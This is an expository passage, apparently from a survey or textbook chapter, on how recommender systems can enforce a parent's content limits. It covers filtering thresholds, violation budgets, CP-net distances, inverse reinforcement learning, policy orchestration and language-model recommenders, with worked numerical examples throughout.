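
A mother who thinks one violation is as bad as nine needless exclusions should want τ = 0.9, and one who puts the ratio at 99 should want τ = 0.99. This is also a trade-off, but it concerns uncertainty about the mother's verdict, and the child's enthusiasm for a film doesn't affect it. The formula requires reliable probabilities. BCTS's linear estimates can't serve as probabilities without adjustment, because they can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

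A service can also account for how little evidence supports an estimate by filtering on the low end of its range. In the simple case where the context is a constant, with v = 0.3, an option with 90 approvals in 99 verdicts has an estimate of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. An option with three approvals in three verdicts has an estimate of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With τ = 0.7, both pass on their central estimates. If the service first subtracts two standard deviations, the values drop to 0.84 and 0.45, and only the option with 99 verdicts passes.

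A filter may also leave nothing to recommend. The "no dose" option prevented this in the warfarin experiment. A film service needs a similar fallback, perhaps a short list the mother has checked herself or an empty screen.

Kalidas, Rossanez and Regino use filtering to enforce constraints that the designers define in advance. Their system, published in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, stores facts about users, items and constraints in *knowledge graphs*, networks of short statements such as "cloxacillin has the adverse effect nausea". An ordinary recommender proposes items, and the system re-ranks and filters them by how well they comply with the ethical, legal and societal constraints for that field. A language model then explains to the user why the recommended items are suitable. The researchers tested the system on films and on treatments for animals, and concluded that it effectively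 ensured compliance. The system can only enforce the constraints in the graph, so the result depends on whether those are complete and correct.

*ELSA Knowledge Graphs for Animal Treatment Recommendations*, by Kalidas, Regino and colleagues, describes how such facts are added to the graphs. Their case is mastitis, a painful udder inflammation, in Dutch dairy cows. A language model splits sentences from source documents into simpler ones and turns each into statements, using a fixed vocabulary of things and relations. An expert then corrects the output. In their example, a sentence about the common side effects of cloxacillin becomes six statements, and the correction step removes a line of commentary that the model had added.

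The corrected example still attaches the label "common" to nausea itself instead of to nausea caused by cloxacillin. If another drug causes nausea only rarely, the graph would label nausea both common and rare, and a filter could not identify which drug to exclude. This kind of extraction might still help the mother who worries about animals dying, because a language model could look for animal deaths in plot summaries and supply the label that the catalogue lacks.

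### A budget for violations

Kalidas and colleagues observe that most research on trustworthy recommenders evaluates the system as a whole and pays little attention to individual recommendations. A budget also constrains the system as a whole. The system must maximise average reward while keeping the average cost of violations at or below a limit b. If each violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, b is the permitted violation rate.

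The usual way to enforce the budget is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ (lambda), which serves as an adjustable penalty. The system shows the film with the highest value of a − λ × cost, and from time to time it updates the penalty:

new λ = λ + η × (violation rate − b), but never below 0

Here η (eta) is the step size. The penalty rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are under it. With a cost of 1 − p, the penalized score ranks films exactly as the weighted sum does when λ = (1 − σ)/σ. So λ sets the same trade-off as σ did, except that the system now adjusts it.

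Suppose the mother's budget is 2%, η is 3, and λ starts at 0.2. In 12% of the slots each week, a horror film leads the best allowed film by 0.4 in appeal, and in the other slots an allowed film leads anyway. In week 1 the penalty is too small, so the service recommends horror in all of those slots:

new λ = 0.2 + 3 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.50

The penalty now exceeds the horror film's lead, so week 2 has no violations:

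new λ = 0.50 + 3 × (0 − 0.02) = 0.44

After another clean week, λ is 0.38. This is below 0.4, so the service recommends the horror film again in week 4. From then on, each bad week raises λ by 0.30 and each clean week lowers it by 0.06, so five clean weeks follow every bad one. The average violation rate is 12%/6 = 2%, which exactly meets the budget, although the service still recommends horror to a nine-year-old every sixth week.

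Averaging violations across users can hide even more. With 100 children, a 2% limit on the average would allow two accounts to show only forbidden films if the other 98 had no violations.

If the mother sets the budget to zero, λ never falls and the violations should eventually stop, but λ rises only when violations occur and somebody reports them. In BCTS, the teacher is no longer there to report them by then, and if the service counts only the violations that its own estimates predict, it will miss the same films that a filter would.

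Companies use constrained learning in live recommenders, though the best-documented constraints concern engagement. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for ranking videos at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company. The method aims to maximise total watch time while keeping the expected totals of other responses, such as likes and shares, above set levels.

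They found it too slow to search for a good multiplier for every response, so they replaced the minimum levels with a different kind of constraint. They first train a separate policy for each of the other responses. Then they train the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to those policies. With a single other policy π₂, the ideal main policy chooses video k with a probability proportional to

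π₂(k) × exp(A(k)/λ)

where A(k) is the video's advantage in watch time. Say π₂ picks video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%, and Y's advantage is one unit larger. At λ = 1 the main policy picks Y about 40% of the time, and at λ = 0.2 about 97%. Here too, enough watch time can outweigh the constraint. But because the formula multiplies, a video to which π₂ gave a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero however long people watched it. A constraint policy that assigned true zeros would therefore act as a filter, though learned policies usually give everything at least a small probability.

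Cai and colleagues ran a live test with randomly chosen groups of users. The table gives the change against the platform's default ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward with a fixed multiplier | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Policy trained on interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

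The company then launched the two-stage method across its production system. Watch time, shares and downloads rose by more than the researchers' thresholds for statistical significance (0.1% for watch time and 1% for interactions). Comments fell, but by less than the threshold. Cai and colleagues attribute the decline to a natural trade-off between commenting and watching. The set-up may also have contributed, because the live system used a single signal for whether a viewer had shared, downloaded or commented, so more shares could make up for fewer comments. Similarly, if a service combined violence and bad language into one penalty, a parent could find that less bad language made up for more violence.

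Their offline tests used a public dataset of 68 million video views, in which users clicked about 38% of the time and marked the video as hated only 0.048% of the time. When the researchers trained one predictor on a sum of all the responses, the estimated rate of hated videos was 28% higher than under a policy that imitated the logged recommendations. The rate was 8% lower with a separate predictor for each response and 19% lower with the two-stage method. Violations of a parent's limit would probably be rare too, which is a good reason to estimate permissibility separately from reward, as BCTS does.

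Another method in the same test, designed to balance all the responses, cut hated videos by 57% and watch time by 7.4%. Cai and colleagues count this as a failure because watch time was the main goal, but a parent might prefer fewer hated videos even with the loss of watch time.

The multipliers in Kuaishou's system stay fixed at the values the engineers chose. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) explains that adaptive multipliers would need target levels, which are hard to specify. Nobody knows the right number of shares, for example, but the mother can easily state her target, which is zero.

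An average makes more sense when what matters is a total. For example, some research cited by Cai and colleagues uses reinforcement learning to give items more equal opportunities for exposure. No single recommendation can be fair or unfair to a film-maker in this sense, so a constraint on the overall distribution is the natural choice.

### Measuring the distance between two rankings

So far the mother's limit has been a number attached to each film. She may find it easier to say which of two films she would rather her daughter watched. Conditional preference networks, or *CP-nets*, store such preferences. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. This statement compares two meals that differ only in the wine.

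One outcome ranks above another if changing one feature at a time, each time for the worse, leads from the first to the second. This leaves some pairs unranked. If a child prefers violent films to gentle ones and cartoons to live action, a violent cartoon ranks first and a gentle live-action film last, but these two preferences don't determine whether she would prefer a gentle cartoon or a violent live-action film.

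Rossi and Loreggia's group propose representing a person's preferences with one CP-net and the ethical principles with another, and measuring the distance between the two rankings. Each pair of outcomes adds 0 if the rankings agree or if neither ranks the pair, and 1 if they rank it in opposite orders. If only one of them ranks the pair, it adds a penalty of at least 0.5 and less than 1. They divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one ranking ranks. Suppose the mother also prefers cartoons but prefers gentle films to violent ones, and the penalty is 0.5.

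| Pair | Child prefers | Mother prefers | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent cartoon, gentle cartoon | Violent | Gentle | 1 |
| Violent live action, gentle live action | Violent | Gentle | 1 |
| Violent cartoon, violent live action | Cartoon | Cartoon | 0 |
| Gentle cartoon, gentle live action | Cartoon | Cartoon | 0 |
| Violent cartoon, gentle live action | Violent cartoon | Unranked | 0.5 |
| Gentle cartoon, violent live action | Unranked | Gentle cartoon | 0.5 |

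The total is 3 over six pairs, a distance of 0.5.

Listing every pair soon becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible films and 550 billion pairs. Loreggia and colleagues show that even checking whether the distance is zero is intractable in general, unless P = NP, a widely doubted conjecture in computer science, is true. They offer two fast approximations that work directly from the preference statements and had an average error of at most 10% in their experiments. *CPMetric* (2018) instead trains a neural network to estimate the distance. Simply comparing the statements would be misleading, because a small edit to a CP-net can change the ranking a lot or hardly at all, depending on which feature it affects.

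Rossi and Mattei describe how a system would use the distance, with two thresholds:

1. Measure the distance between the preferences and the principles. If it is below the first threshold, follow the preferences.
2. Otherwise, go down the person's ranking from the top until a decision is close enough to the principles to pass the second threshold, and choose that one.

The first threshold is risky for a parent's limit because it applies to the distance between whole rankings. Suppose films have ten yes-or-no features, all the preferences are unconditional, and mother and daughter disagree only about violence. With the same penalty of 0.5, the distance is about 0.25. If the first threshold were 0.3, the daughter's preferences would count as close enough, and the service would recommend her favourite kind of film, which is violent.

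The second threshold can be stricter because it applies to one decision at a time. Rossi and Mattei describe it only in words. Suppose the service counts the features of a film that the mother would change. The violent cartoon scores 1 and the gentle cartoon 0, so a threshold of 0 leads to the gentle cartoon and a threshold of 1 allows the violent one. To keep the mother's limit, the service would have to skip the first step and set the second threshold to 0, at least for violence.

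*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) repeats the researchers' view that principles take priority over preferences. The longer version of the paper reports experiments in which following the principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as judged by the person's preferences. That is encouraging, but the result must depend on how often principles and preferences conflict, and for the child who loves horror they conflict regularly.

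A ranking also can't rule anything out. It can put violent films below gentle ones, but if only violent films are available, one of them will still rank first.

### Matching the method to the limit

A strict prohibition calls for a filter with a safe fallback and a threshold that reflects how bad a violation would be. The other methods enforce a strict limit only if they are tuned to behave like a filter, and using a filter is simpler.

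When a constraint is a matter of degree, there are more methods to choose from. If the mother dislikes bad language but would accept some of it in a very good film, a weight represents that trade-off well. Two CP-nets suit people who can rank their options but not score them, and who are willing to compromise, such as a family choosing a film together.

These methods are also easy to combine. For example, to forbid graphic violence and merely discourage bad language, the service can remove every film whose permissibility for violence is below τ, then rank the rest by appeal minus a penalty for bad language.

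A limit on a total, such as "at most one scary film a month", needs more care. A multiplier, as used for a budget, would only keep the average near one, and some months would have three. A counter works better, because once the child has watched one scary film, the filter removes the others until the month ends. Whether a film is allowed then depends on what she has already watched, and showing a mediocre scary film on the 2nd rules out a better one on the 20th. The service therefore has to plan a sequence of choices, perhaps by switching between a policy trained for enjoyment and one trained to keep the limit.

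## Learning constraints on sequences from demonstrations

Suppose the film service also sends notifications to the child's tablet. One notification about a new cartoon is harmless, but a hundred a day may not be, even though nobody could identify one that caused the harm. Judging each notification separately doesn't help here, because the mother would allow any one of them and objects only to the total.

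A contextual bandit can deal with part of this. If the context includes the number of notifications sent so far today, the system can learn that a fourth is unacceptable. But a bandit algorithm chooses as if its choice had no effect on later situations. Suppose the mother would accept one more notification today, and the child opens notifications 30% of the time at four o'clock and 80% of the time at seven. At four o'clock the algorithm compares an expected reward of 0.3 for sending with 0 for waiting, so it sends the notification and uses up the allowance before seven.

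### Planning over states

A *Markov decision process* is a model that includes these consequences. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as the time of day together with the number of notifications already sent
- a set of actions, here sending or waiting
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step
- a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

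The aim is a policy that maximises the discounted total, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. If seven o'clock is one step after four and γ is 0.9, waiting until seven is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and sending at four is worth 0.3, so the best policy is to wait. Researchers call these totals *Q-values*, and an agent can learn them by trial and error. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state.

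"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything that matters about the past. However well a policy learns, it can't reliably keep to a daily limit if its input doesn't include the day's count.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

If the mother can state her limit, such as "three notifications a day", a counter is enough, as it was for scary films. Demonstrations are useful when she can't state it but could manage the notifications herself for a few weeks. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain a record of such behaviour.

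The usual simplification is that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s, a, s′), where φ lists things the designer thinks might matter. For any policy π, the *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of those features that the policy can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

A policy's expected total reward is then w · μ(π). It follows that two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total whatever the weights are. A system that matches the mother's feature expectations therefore does as well as she does by her own standard, even if it never finds out her exact weights. Abbeel and Ng built a method on this in 2004:

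1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.
2. Guess some weights, and compute the best policy for the reward they define.
3. Estimate that policy's feature expectations and compare them with the demonstrator's.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the gap, and repeat.

In an invented example, the two features are the number of notifications the child opens in a day and the number sent after the third, and γ is 1. The mother's days average (1.5, 0). The system starts with weights of (1, 0), which reward only opening. The best policy for those weights sends twelve notifications a day and averages (5, 9), so it sends far more after the third than the mother does. With weights of (1, −1), the penalty for sending a fourth notification is at least as large as any reward from the child opening it. The best policy then stops at three and averages (1.5, 0), the same as the mother.

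Weights of (1, −50) would match her equally well. The demonstrations show that she never sends a fourth notification, but not how bad a fourth would be. In general, many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes several criteria that researchers have added to choose among them. *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021) notes that the fitting functions include trivial ones. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng's method produces a set of candidate weights, and the designer chooses among them by looking at the policies they lead to.

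### Policy orchestration

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, combine a constraint inferred in this way with a reward that the agent can observe directly. Three of the four researchers behind BCTS were on the team. Their system has three parts:

1. A constraint policy. Inverse reinforcement learning turns the demonstrations into a constraint reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well on it.
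2. A reward policy, which the agent learns by trial, with no knowledge of the constraint.
3. An orchestrator, a contextual bandit with just two options, the two policies. At every step it reads the state, picks a policy, and carries out the action which that policy recommends.

The orchestrator uses Thompson sampling as described earlier. The difference is in the number it learns from. After each step it receives

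λ × (r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − λ) × (r_R + γV_R(s′))

Here r_C is the inferred constraint reward for the step and r_R is the observed reward. V_C(s′) and V_R(s′) are the discounted total rewards that the constraint policy and the reward policy could expect from the next state onwards. The equation includes them because an action can look harmless now but lead to a bad outcome later. The user sets λ (lambda), which is not the Lagrange multiplier. The orchestrator should always choose the reward policy at λ = 0 and the constraint policy at λ = 1, so a higher λ is stricter, whereas a higher σ in BCTS is laxer.

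The two V terms are only approximations. Each assumes that one policy will choose every action from the next state on, but the orchestrator may switch policies again at the next step.

Noothigattu and colleagues argue against using the constraint policy all the time because people who are good at showing what to avoid may be poor at earning reward, and because some situations are too dangerous or too dull to demonstrate. They kept the two policies separate, rather than training a single policy on the sum of the two reward functions, so that an observer can see which policy is acting at any moment.

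### The Pac-Man experiment

They tested the system on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but two special dots, called capsules, make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the constraint and gave the agent only 100 demonstrations of play that followed it, without stating the rule.

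The researchers generated these games without human players. They trained a policy with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. As a check, they also ran inverse reinforcement learning on 100 games of unrestricted play. The table gives the inferred weights multiplied by 1,000. The game also deducted one point for each step, which the inferred rewards leave out.

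| Event | Points in the game | Inferred from unrestricted play | Inferred from play that avoids ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot eaten | +10 | +2.44 | +2.84 |
| Game won | +500 | +138.80 | +55.07 |
| Ghost eaten | +200 | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Game lost | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The large negative weight on eating ghosts shows that the method learned the constraint. This was much easier because "ghosts eaten" was already one of the four features, so the method only had to learn the sign and size of its weight.

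Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points out of a possible total of about 2,170. The constraint policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most about 1,370.

Noothigattu and colleagues then trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each of many values of λ and tested each version on 100 more. It ate many ghosts when λ was at or below 0.215 and almost none when λ was above 0.22. One would expect such an abrupt change, since λ sets the relative weight of the two rewards. The researchers rescaled the inferred weights to about the size of the game's own, so eating a ghost adds roughly −930 to the constraint reward and +200 to the game reward. If only these immediate rewards count, they cancel at λ ≈ 0.18. The observed threshold is a little higher, presumably because the values of later states also count.

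That tipping point is of little use outside this set-up. Raising the extra penalty from 1,000 to 2,000 would probably have produced much the same demonstrations, since 1,000 was already enough to keep the player away from ghosts. The size of the inferred penalty therefore depends as much on the algorithm and the rescaling as on how serious the violation is, and the safe range for λ depends on that size.

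At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to play the reward policy while no ghost was scared, switch to the constraint policy as soon as one was, and switch back when the effect wore off. This is sensible, because the rule can only be broken when there is a scared ghost to eat. The pattern is also easy to explain, because the orchestrator's context contained only a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost.

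Switching could not have gained much here, though, because the constraint policy already scored within about 100 points of the maximum for a player that eats no ghosts. The experiment shows that the orchestrator can learn when to use the constraint policy, but it is a weak test of the claim that switching between policies scores higher than using the constraint policy alone.

### What a recommender would need

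This experiment used Pac-Man and did not test recommendations. To use the method, a film service would first need demonstrations of whole sequences. A hundred games might correspond to a hundred days on which the mother picks every notification or every film, which is far more work than marking a list. The service would also need a state that records the relevant history and, as with BCTS, features that track what she minds. She may worry that her daughter is getting restless at bedtime without knowing which feature of the evening is responsible.

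Learning by trial is another obstacle. In Pac-Man, the reward policy learned by playing without any constraint, and the orchestrator trained on 100 games in which eating a ghost hurt nobody. A service can't experiment on a nine-year-old, so it would have to train on recorded data or a simulated child, and it would still need a filter for outright bans. A recommender can also change what its user wants, whereas the maze stays the same whatever the player does.

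Finally, the switching pattern relies on a clear warning. Pac-Man can play greedily until a ghost turns scared and still avoid it easily, but a notification service that acts greedily until a child is visibly hooked has switched too late. The term V_C is meant to prevent this by lowering the value of states that lead to trouble, but it works only if the orchestrator's context includes early signs that the child is getting hooked.

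### Ethics shaping

Demonstrations of the task itself are hard to collect. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) try to do without them. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. To train a shopping robot, one could record people walking around any shopping district, as long as their goals vary enough to cancel out.

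Their method builds a "human policy" from the recorded choices and compares it with the agent's policy in each state. It then adjusts the reward:

- If the agent is more likely than people to take an action, and people almost never take it, the agent receives a penalty.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take an action, and people nearly always take it, the agent receives a bonus.
- In all other cases the reward stays as it was.

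The penalty or bonus grows with how much the two policies differ, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two thresholds define "almost never" and "nearly always".

Wu and Lin tested this on three small simulations. In one, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid to fetch milk, in a room with 16 babies, five of them crying. Its own reward depends only on getting the milk quickly. After shaping, it learned to step around the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it helped more babies than the simulated humans did. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so the robot had many ways to behave well with little delay. In a driving simulation, shaping led the car to hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions. When the task was to pick up confused elderly people from the road, which requires driving towards them, the car rescued more of them but earned slightly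 less reward. In all three simulations, a program generated the "human" data by following ethical rules, so the experiments did not test the central assumption.

That assumption suits rules that almost everyone follows, like not running over babies, but it suits a parent's limit poorly, because what most families watch doesn't show what this mother allows. The formula for the human policy adds to the problem by assuming that each state has a single right action and counting every recorded choice as a vote on which action that is. With the confidence setting that Wu and Lin used, 0.95, the odds between two actions are 19 raised to the difference in their votes. If 52 people chose a cartoon and 50 chose a documentary, the formula makes the cartoon 361 times as likely to be right. In a film catalogue, it would treat nearly every film except the most popular as something people almost never choose,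 and the method would penalise it.

Wu and Lin also claim an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning for norms that are complex in time. They propose to keep updating the vote counts, so that a norm fades once people stop following it. This handles norms that change, but it doesn't help with a norm about a sequence, such as a daily maximum, unless the state already contains the count. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that shaping also produces only one policy, so an observer can't tell whether the agent is pursuing the task or following the norm.

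### Is the constraint policy "ethical"?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to how researchers describe such systems. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what all normative standards have in common, whether they concern morality, prudence or belief. A standard view in the field is that these domains are separate, so an action can serve the agent's own interests and still be morally wrong.

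They apply this to reinforcement learning as follows. If an agent's reward function represents its interests, an action with a positive reward is good for the agent, and an action that belongs to the optimal policy is right for it. To call an action *morally* good or right in the same sense, the system needs a distinct moral reward function. Policy orchestration has none. The constraint reward in the table above also pays for eating dots and winning. A full board of 97 dots is worth about 275 on that scale, against 971 for avoiding one ghost. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this reward blends the game's goals with intended moral penalties, and that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. (They print the weight for winning ten times too high, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

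The description of the reward is correct. But part of the objection is about the label "ethical", and Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues don't call the constraint policy that, though they seem to imply it. In the 2018 paper, the constraints might come from laws or business guidelines as well as from moral values, though a 2019 version has "ethical values" in its title. Knoks and Slavkovik also say that their criterion should not be decisive, only that an approach is more promising, other things being equal, if it can be described in these terms.

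A more practical reply is to separate the two parts of the reward by keeping the weight on eating ghosts and setting the others to zero, since the reward policy already covers dots and winning. This works when the features have clear names and someone is willing to decide which of them are moral. Separating them automatically is harder. One might subtract the weights inferred from unrestricted play from those inferred from constrained play, hoping that the difference is the constraint. In the table, the difference for ghosts is negative, as it should be (about −1,253), but the difference for losing the game is +715, so the resulting "moral" reward would encourage the agent to lose.

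Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the functions in strict order. Its agent serves the highest value first and considers the next only to choose among policies that serve the first equally well. This ranking is close to the strict priority that a parent's ban requires. They object that the order never changes, although most philosophers hold that the importance of keeping a promise, for example, depends on the situation.

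If the film service checks its recommendations against the mother's verdicts rather than the inferred reward, it can report how well they stay within her limit without claiming that either the software or the limit is moral.

### When demonstrators disagree

All of this assumes one demonstrator, or several who agree. Suppose both parents demonstrate, and the mother avoids violent films but is relaxed about bedtime, while the father is strict about bedtime but relaxed about violent films. Pooling their demonstrations would produce an average profile that matches neither parent.

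Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, infer a separate reward function for each demonstrator and then ask questions to find out how to weigh them:

1. Run inverse reinforcement learning on each person's demonstrations separately.
2. Start with a probability distribution over the weights w, treating all non-negative weights up to a fixed total size as equally likely.
3. Train the agent for a while on the average weighted reward.
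4. From the agent's recent behaviour, select two sequences whose comparison should narrow down the weights most, and ask a judge which is better.
5. Update the distribution and return to step 3.

The update assumes that the judge prefers sequence A to sequence B with probability

exp(w · r(A)) / (exp(w · r(A)) + exp(w · r(B)))

where r(A) lists the total reward of A under each demonstrator's function. Suppose week A scores 2 by the mother's function and 0 by the father's, and week B scores 0 and 1. Equal weights of (0.5, 0.5) predict that the judge picks B 38% of the time, and weights of (0.2, 0.8) predict 60%. If those were the only two possibilities and equally likely at first, an answer of "B" would raise the probability of (0.2, 0.8) from 50% to 61%. Because the weights come from comparisons, the arbitrary scale of inferred rewards does less harm than it does in policy orchestration.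 The researchers also divide each function by what its own demonstrator's policy typically earns.

Peschl and colleagues first tested their method in a burning room with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent's built-in reward covered only the fire, and 50 synthetic demonstrations showed how to rescue people. After 25 comparisons judged by a program that always put people first, the agent saved 5.76 of the six people on average and spent about 40 time steps on the fire. A well-known method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone needed 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps on the fire. Peschl and colleagues gave this method extra comparisons because it lacked the demonstrations and the fire reward, so the gap between 25 and 1,000 is not purely a gain in efficiency.

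In the second test, the demonstrators actually disagreed. An agent delivers packages in a larger grid, where it can also help people or clean dirty tiles, and it breaks any vase it steps on. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. With 25 comparisons per run, the agent closely matched most of the mixtures of delivering, helping and cleaning that the researchers asked for. It broke more vases when the judge favoured deliveries, because the delivery reward did not account for vases.

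Another experiment used a hostile judge, who always preferred the sequence with more broken vases. With the delivery reward removed, the number of broken vases still fell during training. Both inferred functions discouraged breaking vases, so no mixture of them with non-negative weights could encourage it. Similarly, a judge could not get a film recommended if both parents avoid it, but could if only the mother avoids it, by putting enough weight on the father's function. If each parent is supposed to have a veto, the service should filter by both sets of limits and use MORAL only for the films that remain.

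The method also needs consistent answers. When 10% of the replies were random, the agent matched the requested mixture much less closely, although well-chosen questions with 30% random replies still did slightly better than random questions with perfect replies. A single judge gives all the answers, so MORAL leaves open who should decide when the parents disagree, but that person makes a few comparisons instead of setting a weight. The result is less transparent, because the agent ends up with one blended policy and no record of whose norm it is following.

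Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, don't look for a single compromise. They assume that people in a society broadly agree on what a value means (which of two journeys is more comfortable, say) but differ in how much they care about it. Their algorithm learns the shared meanings together with several sets of weights, one for each group of people:

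1. Assign each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices.
2. Retrain the shared meanings and each group's weights on the choices of its members, giving priority to the meanings and pushing the two most similar groups apart.
3. Repeat, and from time to time add or remove a group or disturb the weights at random, to escape from poor solutions.

The algorithm was applied to 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The values were speed, low cost and comfort. With one set of weights on these values for everyone, the model agreed with 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average. With three groups, each with its own weights, it agreed with 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, cared almost entirely about comfort. About 88 people cared mainly about speed, and 38 about cost. The algorithm was not given people's reasons for travelling,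 but the speed group had well over twice the average share of business trips, and the cost group had nearly twice the average share of shopping trips.

These groups look realistic, though "comfort" may be partly a catch-all. The researchers defined it as fewer changes and more frequent trains, and left the model to decide the 28% of cases where the two conflicted. They suggest that the model may have used this freedom to explain choices that had other causes. A plain model with no named values agreed with about 96% of people's choices, some 12 percentage points more than the model that explained them through three simple values.

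Each choice here was a single journey. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extend the approach to sequences of decisions in their 2026 article. They represent each value as a separate reward in a Markov decision process and combine the rewards using each person's weights. They test the method in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

A film service could use such groups for a new account. A few comparisons might place a mother among parents who worry mostly about violence or among those who worry about screen time, and the service could start from that group's weights. But if the weights were as accurate as those for the rail travellers, they would mispredict about one choice in six or seven. That error rate is tolerable for a first guess at her preferences but far too high for a limit, so the service would still need her own verdicts before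 enforcing one.

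## Language-model recommenders and limits stated in words

A parent who would rather not mark films or demonstrate anything can type "Nothing gory, and she's terrified of guns" in a few seconds. A large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues) can usually interpret the sentence. It is harder for the software to identify which films contain guns and leave them out even when they match the rest of the request best.

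### How a conversational recommender works

In a conversational recommender, the user describes what they want in ordinary words and can respond to the suggestions. Older systems picked from a fixed catalogue. A system built on a language model works like this:

1. The service gives the model an instruction to act as a film recommender, followed by the conversation so far.
2. The model writes a list of titles, in the same way that it writes any other text.
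3. The service matches the titles to its catalogue and shows the films.
4. The user replies, perhaps with "seen it, something lighter?", and the reply becomes part of the conversation for the next round.

The user's tastes and limits both affect which titles the model is likely to write, but no step scores each film's appeal and permissibility separately. The service therefore has no permissibility score to compare with a threshold. It can train the model until the limits have enough influence on the list, or add a separate check that scores the films for permissibility.

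*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the KDD data-mining conference, does the first. Its opening example is a request for a film for an eight-year-old girl. The film must have a heroine who fights monsters or the undead, but no gore or jump scares, and the user has a severe phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* has the right heroine but breaks the limits, so the researchers suggest *Coraline* instead.

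### What general safety training misses

Developers already train language models to avoid harmful replies, typically by having people or another model judge sample replies and then training the model to produce replies that score well. The judges decide whether a reply is acceptable in general. Recommending a horror film to an adult is acceptable, so this training doesn't discourage it. Nor should it, because a general limit strict enough for the nine-year-old would make the service useless to her mother.

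*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models take the particular user into account. The researchers collected 157 user profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with the given profile. In one, a person with alcohol use disorder asks a shopping agent to buy beer. The 18 models tested received the profile along with each request, but on average they refused only 18.6% of the requests. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. Three of the 18 were Llama Guard models, which Meta built to detect harmful content, and they refused 4% to 6%.

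All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Some of the expected refusals are debatable, such as refusing to tell a convicted arsonist how to start a fire quickly. But the results suggest that good general safety training helps little with personal limits, even when the model is given the relevant fact. A recommender has an easier option than refusing, because it can suggest another film.

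### Scoring a film against a sensitivity

To train and test their system, Hao and colleagues needed to know which films break which limits. They built a *safety oracle*, a fixed procedure that scores how far a film conflicts with a user's sensitivity. It covers 24,408 films and combines two sources:

- The IMDb Parent Guide rates films as none, mild, moderate or severe on five dimensions: sex and nudity, violence and gore, profanity, alcohol and drugs, and frightening scenes. The oracle turns these ratings into severities from 0 to 3.
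- DoesTheDogDie is a website where volunteers answer specific questions about films, such as whether an animal dies or whether there are jump scares.

The researchers used a language model to group more than 200 of the website's warnings into 20 sensitivities, which they call traits. Each trait t has a list of warnings to avoid and five weights, w(t), which represent how much each Parent Guide dimension matters to someone with that trait. A language model proposed the weights and the researchers checked them by hand. If s(m) is the list of film m's five severities, its basic risk for trait t is

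risk(m, t) = w(t) · s(m) / (3 × the sum of the weights)

The 3 is the highest possible severity, so the result always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a trait has a weight of 0.7 on violence, 0.3 on frightening scenes and 0 on everything else. A film with severe violence (3) and moderately frightening scenes (2) has a risk of

(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2) / 3 = (2.1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.9

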